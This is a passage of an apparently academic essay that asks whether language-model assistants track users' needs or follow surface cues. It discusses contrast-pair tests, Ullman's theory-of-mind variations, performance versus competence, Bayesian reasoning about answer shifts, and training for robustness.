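| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| People | 96 | 10 | 87 |

This is some of the best evidence that current models can follow a change in what the user needs. The versions have the same layout, tone and question, and nearly the same length, yet even the weakest model's choices moved by 41 points. Nine of the ten models did worse than people, but the comparison favours people because their own ratings decided which pairs to include.

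Unexpectedly, all ten models more often acted on a requirement that didn't exist than missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect in the first column, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the more cautious action for both versions. A test that included only the first version would have counted those answers as successes. The models missed real requirements mainly in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination.

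Li, Zhang and colleagues also examined how distance and the need for the car combine. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" from seven open models. Let s(d) be the natural logarithm of P(walk)/P(drive) at distance *d*. They found that

s(d) for a car wash ≈ s(d) for a coffee shop + δ

where δ is a roughly constant negative number for each model. The need for the car divided the odds of "walk" by about 7 in one model and by about 24,000 in another. But if that need had fully determined the answer, distance would have stopped mattering, and it still mattered in all seven. Six of the models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

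These probabilities came from the first word after a fixed "Final:", so the models couldn't reason before answering. Like other log-likelihood scores, they may not match what a model would write in a normal reply.

Asking a model to state the goal first can help. In Jo (2026), *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly in 20 attempts without instructions, but it was right in 85% of attempts when the prompt made it describe the situation and the task first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 attempts with these instructions alone, but in only 0 to 30% when they were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products. The user's need was the same throughout, so the surrounding text affected whether the model used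 what it knew.

Neither experiment included a version where walking was right, so some of the gain could come from a general preference for driving. This is less likely for Sonnet 4.6, because all 100 of its correct replies mentioned that the car had to be there. But Li, Zhang and colleagues found that it can happen with GPT-5.4. One prompt raised the model's accuracy by 9 points on requests with a hidden requirement but didn't improve its ability to tell the paired versions apart.

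An experimenter could test requests with missing details in the same way. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child and doesn't mention the child's age or weight, the assistant should ask. If the parent has already given those details and the product's strength, another question only delays the answer. An assistant that always asks would do well on a test with only incomplete requests, so the test needs both versions.

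### Combining both halves of the test

An experimenter can change both the need and the surface features of the same requests. For the question about ibuprofen, this gives four versions, in which the user takes either an antacid or a blood thinner and the message either has typing errors or doesn't. The advice should change with the medicine but not with the typing errors. The version with both the blood thinner and the errors also shows whether the errors make the assistant less likely to react to the blood thinner.

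The following numbers are illustrative. Systems A and B each choose between two answers, and both have a noise floor of 4%. The table also includes two deliberately useless systems. C always gives the same answer, and D nearly always switches its answer when anything in the prompt changes.

| System | Changes its answer correctly when the need changes (%) | Flips when only the surface changes (%) | Surface flips above the noise floor (points) |
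|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 86 |

(C and D have no random variation except that D fails to switch 10% of the time. For simplicity, its noise floor is also set at 4%.)

We need both numbers to see that A changes its answer mostly when it should. C would seem better than A if we looked only at surface changes, and D would if we looked only at changes in need. B changes its answer twice as often when it shouldn't as when it should, which is very hard to reconcile with the idea that an estimate of the need guides its answers.

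The need-tracking reading predicts A's result. B's result fits the cue-following reading better, but brittleness could also explain it. Comparing B's surface flips with the effect of arbitrary paraphrases would help distinguish the two explanations. Measuring A's small excess also requires a large sample. With 1,000 items, and treating the two flip rates as independent, the excess would have a standard error of about 1 point, so even a measured excess of 2 points could reflect a true excess close to zero.

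Different processes can produce the behaviour these scores measure. A could have learned very many specific cues, so its 85% would be stronger evidence if the requests combined facts in unfamiliar ways. B could contain a good estimate of the need that has too little influence on its answer, much as GLM-5.1 recognised obstacles and then went along with the plan.

The seventh model in the distance experiment, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving to the car wash and preferred walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so it would pass a test with just those two questions. But correct answers can be misleading. Distance still affected the model's answer about the car wash, just as it did in the six models that got the question wrong. Its preference for walking was weak even for the coffee shop, so a small effect from needing the car was enough to reverse it.

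## How far the shifts support the cue-following reading

Need-irrelevant features do sometimes change an assistant's answer, but supporting the cue-following reading takes a further argument. The robustness strategy provides a template for one, which Grzankowski and colleagues break into three steps. First, if a system has some ability, it should do well at every type of task for which that ability is enough. Second, the system fails at one of these tasks. Third, we should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

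Applied to need-tracking, the argument goes like this:

1. If an estimate of the user's need guides an assistant's answers, they should stay the same when only a need-irrelevant feature changes.
2. The answers sometimes change by more than the noise floor.
3. So an estimate of the need is a worse explanation of the assistant's good answers than it seemed.
4. Learned responses to cues explain both the good answers and the shifts, so we should become more confident in the cue-following reading.

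The last step goes beyond the robustness strategy, which lowers our confidence in an ability without supporting any particular alternative. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. The tutor may suspect that the student memorised the answers to reused questions, which is a good explanation because it accounts for both results. The cue-following reading likewise has to explain why an assistant's answers shift with some features and not with others.

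### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

In one prominent case, researchers used this strategy to study *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. GPT-3.5 had performed about as well as a nine-year-old on some standard tests. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label. She should believe that the bag contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99%.

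Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the story so that Sam had no reason to believe the bag held chocolate. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. Altered stories are useful because a model may have seen the originals in training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the training data of the later GPT-4 probably included published tests of this kind.

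Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine gets 100 simple products right, such as 5 × 5, and then fails completely at 213 × 261. Its score is about 99%, but it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. Similarly, the crude rule that people believe what a label says explains both GPT-3.5's right answer to the original story and its wrong answers to the altered ones.

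A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) illustrates this with the mirror test. An animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it looks in a mirror and touches the dot, which suggests that it recognises itself. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would also pass, but without recognising itself. On the cue-following reading, assistants are vastly more complicated versions of this robot, so good answers alone can't refute that reading.

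However, Ullman's main edits all change the right answer, so, like contrast sets, they test whether a system reacts when it should. The paper's only edit that leaves the right answer unchanged was accidental. An earlier version had reported that GPT-3.5 also gave the wrong answer when asked what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. Ullman traced the error to a stray double space in the prompt. GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36% with a single space, but "chocolate", at 53%, with a double space. The rule about labels can't explain why a space should matter, and the two answers were close enough for a small change to reverse their order.

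The persuasive part of this case is GPT-3.5's failure to use the new words' meanings. Most experiments on surface features just show answers changing when they shouldn't, which supports cue-following only if the changes fit a pattern that training could have taught.

### When an ability doesn't show

A failure doesn't always mean that an ability is missing. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks when a machine's mistake that people wouldn't make reflects a deep difference and when it is only superficial.

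Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without assuming that a model knows anything. *Performance* is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and *competence* is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They observe that researchers often question whether a model's success shows competence, but seldom question whether its failure shows a lack of it.

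They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide competence:

- **Extra demands.** A test may require a skill other than the one it is meant to measure. Models often seem worse at grammar when a prompt asks them which of two sentences is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences themselves.
- **Too little computation.** One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few internal steps it favoured "jars", but after more steps it favoured "glow sticks", which is right.
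- **Interference.** Small networks that have learned a general method for a kind of addition can still give wrong answers, because they also retain memorised ones.

All three could affect an assistant that tracks users' needs. Garbled words make a request harder to read, and an instruction to reply with a single letter leaves no room for reasoning. A habit from training could also override a good estimate of what the user needs. This may have happened when GLM-5.1 identified the obstacle in a user's plan but went along with the plan anyway.

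We can test an explanation of this kind by removing the suspected obstacle. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) does this with 14 stories about transparent containers. GPT-4 had to choose between the contents and the label, and it was right about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding that anyone could see inside made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised accuracy to between 36 and 40%, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. When she instead recognised what the label said, accuracy was 27%, so the extra length can't explain the gain. GPT-4 was failing to connect seeing with recognising, rather than reacting at random to altered text.

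A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind, so the added sentence may have removed the hard part of the task.

Need-tracking raises the same difficulty, because no result can count against it if its defenders can blame every failure on performance. It seems fair to blame performance only if the obstacle is separate from the ability and the answers recover without it. Counting the letters in a word is separate from tracking needs, but coping with typing errors, bad temper and poor English mostly isn't, because people who need help often write that way. An assistant that estimates needs well only from tidy messages has a limited version of the ability. Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept very demanding tests for products that could harm users, but prefer tests with few extra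 demands when the aim is to understand a model.

### Biases in people

Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that we don't deny people an ability because they make predictable mistakes with it. People sometimes judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone, which is impossible, but psychologists don't conclude that people can't reason about probability. Similarly, after studying a list with words like "bed", "tired" and "dream", many people confidently remember "sleep", which wasn't on it.

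Grzankowski and colleagues compare the models that kept giving the usual solution to the altered surgeon riddle with people who experience the Moses illusion. These people overlook that a question about the Ark names Moses instead of Noah. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a learned answer before the altered detail has any effect.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *anthropofabulation* for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Anyone who expects an assistant that tracks users' needs to be completely unaffected by rudeness risks making this mistake, since trainee doctors diagnosed difficult patients less accurately.

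A defender of the cue-following reading has two good replies. First, the shifts in people and models aren't alike. The biases in doctors mostly involve features with some meaning, such as a request or an insult, and nobody has shown that a diagnosis depends on line breaks at the end of a referral letter. Second, the shifts may differ in size even when people and models have trouble with the same material. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also did worse on altered theory-of-mind stories, but models did significantly worse than people.

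The other reply is that equal shifts need not count equally, because we have independent evidence that people care about needs. We believe that doctors track their patients' needs partly because their advice is good, but also because we see them ask questions, follow up and admit mistakes, sometimes against their own interests. We also know from our own experience what it is like to try to help someone. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that we have much more evidence about a person we meet than about a chatbot. Ullman similarly argues that theory-of-mind tests can be valid for children and still leave us doubtful about a model that passes them, because we know more about children than their answers.

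The second reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it weakens the argument from shifts.

If a doctor and an assistant show the same shift in their answers and we judge them differently, the difference comes from what we already believed about them. We may learn equally little about both from the shift itself.

### How stable need-tracking has to be

The premise that anyone who tracks people's needs should give the same answer when only the wording changes is too strict as it stands, since many of the doctors in the framing experiments would fail it. A very loose standard is no better, because a printed leaflet could meet it by giving many people what they need without estimating what any of them needs.

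Before we can treat a failure as evidence that a system lacks an ability, we have to decide which features are essential to the ability and which merely accompany it in people. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the *specificity problem*. For example, people tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is essential to belief, a system without it has no beliefs. But if we require very little for belief, even a chess computer has beliefs.

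We can reasonably say that an assistant tracks a need if changes in the need affect its answers much more than changes in surface features do, including in unfamiliar requests. The assistant doesn't have to work as people do to meet this standard. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a model that has learned its own general method of addition with one that looks up memorised sums. The first is competent even if people add differently, because it can handle new sums.

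The standard is a matter of degree, but some cases clearly fall short of it. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a catastrophic pattern of errors could be strong evidence against an ability. An assistant that changes its answer twice as often when it shouldn't as when it should tracks needs poorly by almost any standard. A shift of two or three points is much harder to interpret.

### What one shift is worth

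Bayes' rule shows how much a shift should change our minds. All the probabilities in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose we give the two readings even odds, and an experiment then finds a shift. If an assistant that follows cues would show the shift with probability 0.95, and one that tracks needs would show it with probability 0.80, our credence in cue-following becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

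If need-trackers rarely shifted, with a probability of only 0.20, it would be

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83

The same observation changes our estimate by 4 points in one case and by 33 in the other only because the probability for need-trackers differs. Raising the 0.95 to 1 would only increase the 54% to 56%.

Doctors are supposed to respond to needs, yet their decisions shifted with the framing of survival figures, requests for a drug and difficult behaviour. For features like these, 0.80 may be a reasonable probability that a model that tracks needs would still shift. A lower figure seems better for capital letters or a different conjunction, which had no significant effect on people in the labelling experiment. But people are an imperfect guide, because a model receives text as tokens and could track needs while still reacting to a space that a person would hardly notice. We therefore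 have to set the probability separately for each feature, using figures from people only as a starting point.

The even odds are open to dispute too. Ullman recommends a strong initial presumption against theory of mind in models, partly because people readily see minds where there are none. Grzankowski and colleagues would grant models simple mental states, such as beliefs, unless there is a reason not to. Need-tracking is a claim about function, so Ullman's worry applies to it less directly. In any case, if the shifts have a probability of 0.95 under cue-following and 0.80 under need-tracking, they change any starting estimate only slightly. Someone who starts at 90% for cue-following ends at 91%, and someone who starts at 20% ends at 23%. For a doctor we know well, a starting estimate of 1% rises to 1.2%.

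Ten independent shifts of this kind would together raise a 50% probability to about 85%. But the findings from experiments on assistants aren't independent. Once we know that stray line breaks can disrupt a model's answers, we already expect separators and spacing to cause trouble, so finding that they do adds less evidence.

With enough questions and runs, an experimenter will find some tiny shift in almost any system. The probability of a shift is then close to 1 whether or not the assistant only follows cues, so finding one is almost no evidence either way. Finding no shift can be more informative. If the probability of a shift is 0.95 for an assistant that only follows cues and 0.80 for one that doesn't, finding none would lower our credence in cue-following from 50% to 20%, provided that the assistant still reacted when the need changed.

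### Which shifts tell the readings apart

How strongly a shift supports cue-following depends on whether the feature pushes answers in a consistent direction, whether it affects questions that the assistant otherwise answers reliably, and whether it pushes towards answers that raters reward. The table ranks five patterns from least to most favourable to cue-following. The probabilities are again illustrative, and the last column assumes even prior odds.

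| Pattern | Probability if the assistant follows cues | Probability if it tracks needs | Credence in cue-following (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes on hard questions | 0.90 | 0.85 | 51 |
| Consistent shift on hard questions, not towards what raters reward | 0.60 | 0.50 | 55 |
| Random changes on easy questions | 0.40 | 0.30 | 57 |
| Consistent shift on hard questions, towards what raters reward | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67 |
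| Consistent shift on easy questions, towards what raters reward | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86 |

Random changes in answers to hard questions are almost no evidence of cue-following, because almost anything can reverse a close decision. The large and opposite effects of "please" on graduate science questions fit this pattern. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found something similar in four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. On average, 54% of the variation between wordings depended on the combination of wording and question, rather than on some wordings being better in general. A fixed response to certain wordings can't explain that 54%.

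A preference for the first option in a list is more consistent, but it has no clear link to approval, and an assistant that tracks users' needs could show the same preference when it was unsure of the answer. Random changes on easy questions would be surprising on either reading and would suggest brittleness.

A shift towards what raters reward is stronger evidence for the cue-following reading, which specifically predicts it. Llama 2's drop in accuracy after insults comes close to such a shift, since most of the drop appeared only after chat training. The evidence would be stronger still on easy questions, because the cue would have to outweigh an answer that the assistant could otherwise give reliably. Claude 3 Opus partly fits this description, since it lost 26 points with the less educated Iranian user on science questions that it answered almost perfectly without a biography. But nobody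 has shown that raters preferred worse answers for such users. Researchers would have to measure that preference before looking at the shifts, because afterwards they could match almost any shift to some preference.

### Tracking needs through fallible cues

An assistant can learn about a need only through cues, so an assistant that follows cues may also be tracking needs. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model*, from the mid-20th century, describes human judgement in a similar way. A person judges something they can't observe directly, such as how ill a patient is, from several signs that are each only loosely related to it. The judgement will be good if the signs are informative and the person gives each about the right weight.

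Later researchers expressed this as an equation. When both the judgement and the true value are numbers, then, leaving out a term that is often small,

accuracy ≈ G × R_e × R_s

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgements and the true values. R_e is how well the best weighting of the cues predicts the true value, R_s is how consistently the judge applies their own weighting, and G is how closely the predictions of the two weightings agree.

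Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant rates how urgently patients need care, and the cues in their messages allow its ratings to correlate with actual need at 0.8 at best. If the assistant uses the cues consistently (R_s = 0.9) and weights them well (G = 0.95), its accuracy is about 0.68. With the same weighting but erratic use (R_s = 0.6), accuracy falls to 0.46. If it is very consistent (R_s = 0.95) but gives too much weight to irrelevant features (G = 0.5), accuracy is 0.38. Brittleness lowers R_s, and a misleading lesson from training lowers G. In all three cases, the ratings still correlate with actual need to some extent.

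On this intermediate reading, some shifts are a side effect of sensible habits. If people who make typing errors are often in a hurry, an assistant may reasonably learn to give shorter answers to messages that contain errors. An experimenter who adds errors at random breaks that connection. Brunswik argued that experiments should sample the situations in which people normally make judgements, partly to preserve such connections. A test with randomly assigned features can show how much a cue affects answers, but not how often that effect makes them worse in ordinary use.

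The intermediate reading still differs from cue-following because it requires the assistant to use the cues to estimate what the user needs. Different cues to the same need should then have similar effects, and a change in the estimate should change every part of the answer that depends on it. If a parent mentions that a feverish child has become hard to wake, the assistant should put the advice to get emergency help first, leave out the background on fevers and stop suggesting home remedies, whichever words the parent used. Clear evidence of the need should also make weak cues such as tone matter less. If the assistant had only learned a separate response to each cue, we would have little reason to expect these effects together, especially with unfamiliar wording.

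### Whether training for robustness would settle it

Developers can train a model to be less sensitive to surface features, but the shifts could disappear without any change in how the model works. Hu and colleagues imagine a program that multiplies by looking up products in a table. Whenever it fails, it adds the missing product to the table, so its scores rise even though it never learns to calculate. They call this *training away* a test.

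Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote exam questions in multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended formats. Of the questions a model solved in at least one format, they measured the share it solved in all four. For GLM4-9B, an open model, training on all four formats raised this share from 15.8% to 21.3%. When only 30% of the training questions appeared in all four formats, the share was still 18.8 to 19.7%. The same amount of training on multiple-choice questions alone left it at 14.8%, so the gain came from the variety of formats rather than from extra practice.

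These shares understate the model's stability because it can guess the answer to a true-or-false question, and a lucky guess counts as solving the question in one format. The published scores can also be compared for only the questions that GLM4-9B solved in the fill-in-the-blank format, the hardest of the four. It solved 49% of these in every format before training, 60% after training, and 53% after the extra multiple-choice training. Training therefore helped, but the model still failed at least 40% of these questions in one or more of the other formats.

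Sadrieh examined how each wording of an example pushes a model's internal numbers up or down during such training. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of these numbers, and averaging the pushes cancelled about a fifth of their strength. Sadrieh's methods find the majority direction for each number and discard the pushes that oppose it. In the two smallest models, this roughly halved the variation between wordings, even on new tasks. The two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with a method that adjusts fewer numbers, didn't show the same advantage.

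More consistent answers weren't always better. Sadrieh looked at six questions on which an ordinarily trained model had been especially unstable. A model trained with one of the new methods answered four of them consistently across all wordings, but one of those four answers was wrong. Sadrieh also tested an older method that penalises a model for responding differently to different wordings. In the Llama models, this method produced the most consistent outputs on the training tasks but lost this advantage on new tasks.

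The cue-following reading predicts that training of this kind will succeed, so success wouldn't refute it. If every wording of a question goes with the same approved answer, the wording stops being a useful cue, and a system that follows cues should learn to ignore it. A system that tracks needs should improve as well. Stability across features that the training never varied would be more informative. For example, if a model trained on many layouts and wordings also became less sensitive to insults or to a user's nationality, that would be hard to explain as a series of separate corrections. But Grzankowski and colleagues note that it is unclear how new a test has to be before success on it rules out memorisation, and the same uncertainty applies to new features.

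Training a model to answer every version of a prompt in the same way could also teach it to ignore details that matter. It might learn to disregard "I am a nurse" or a mention of a blood thinner along with stray spaces and typing errors. Some of its answers would then be dangerous, even though they would be very stable across versions of the prompt.
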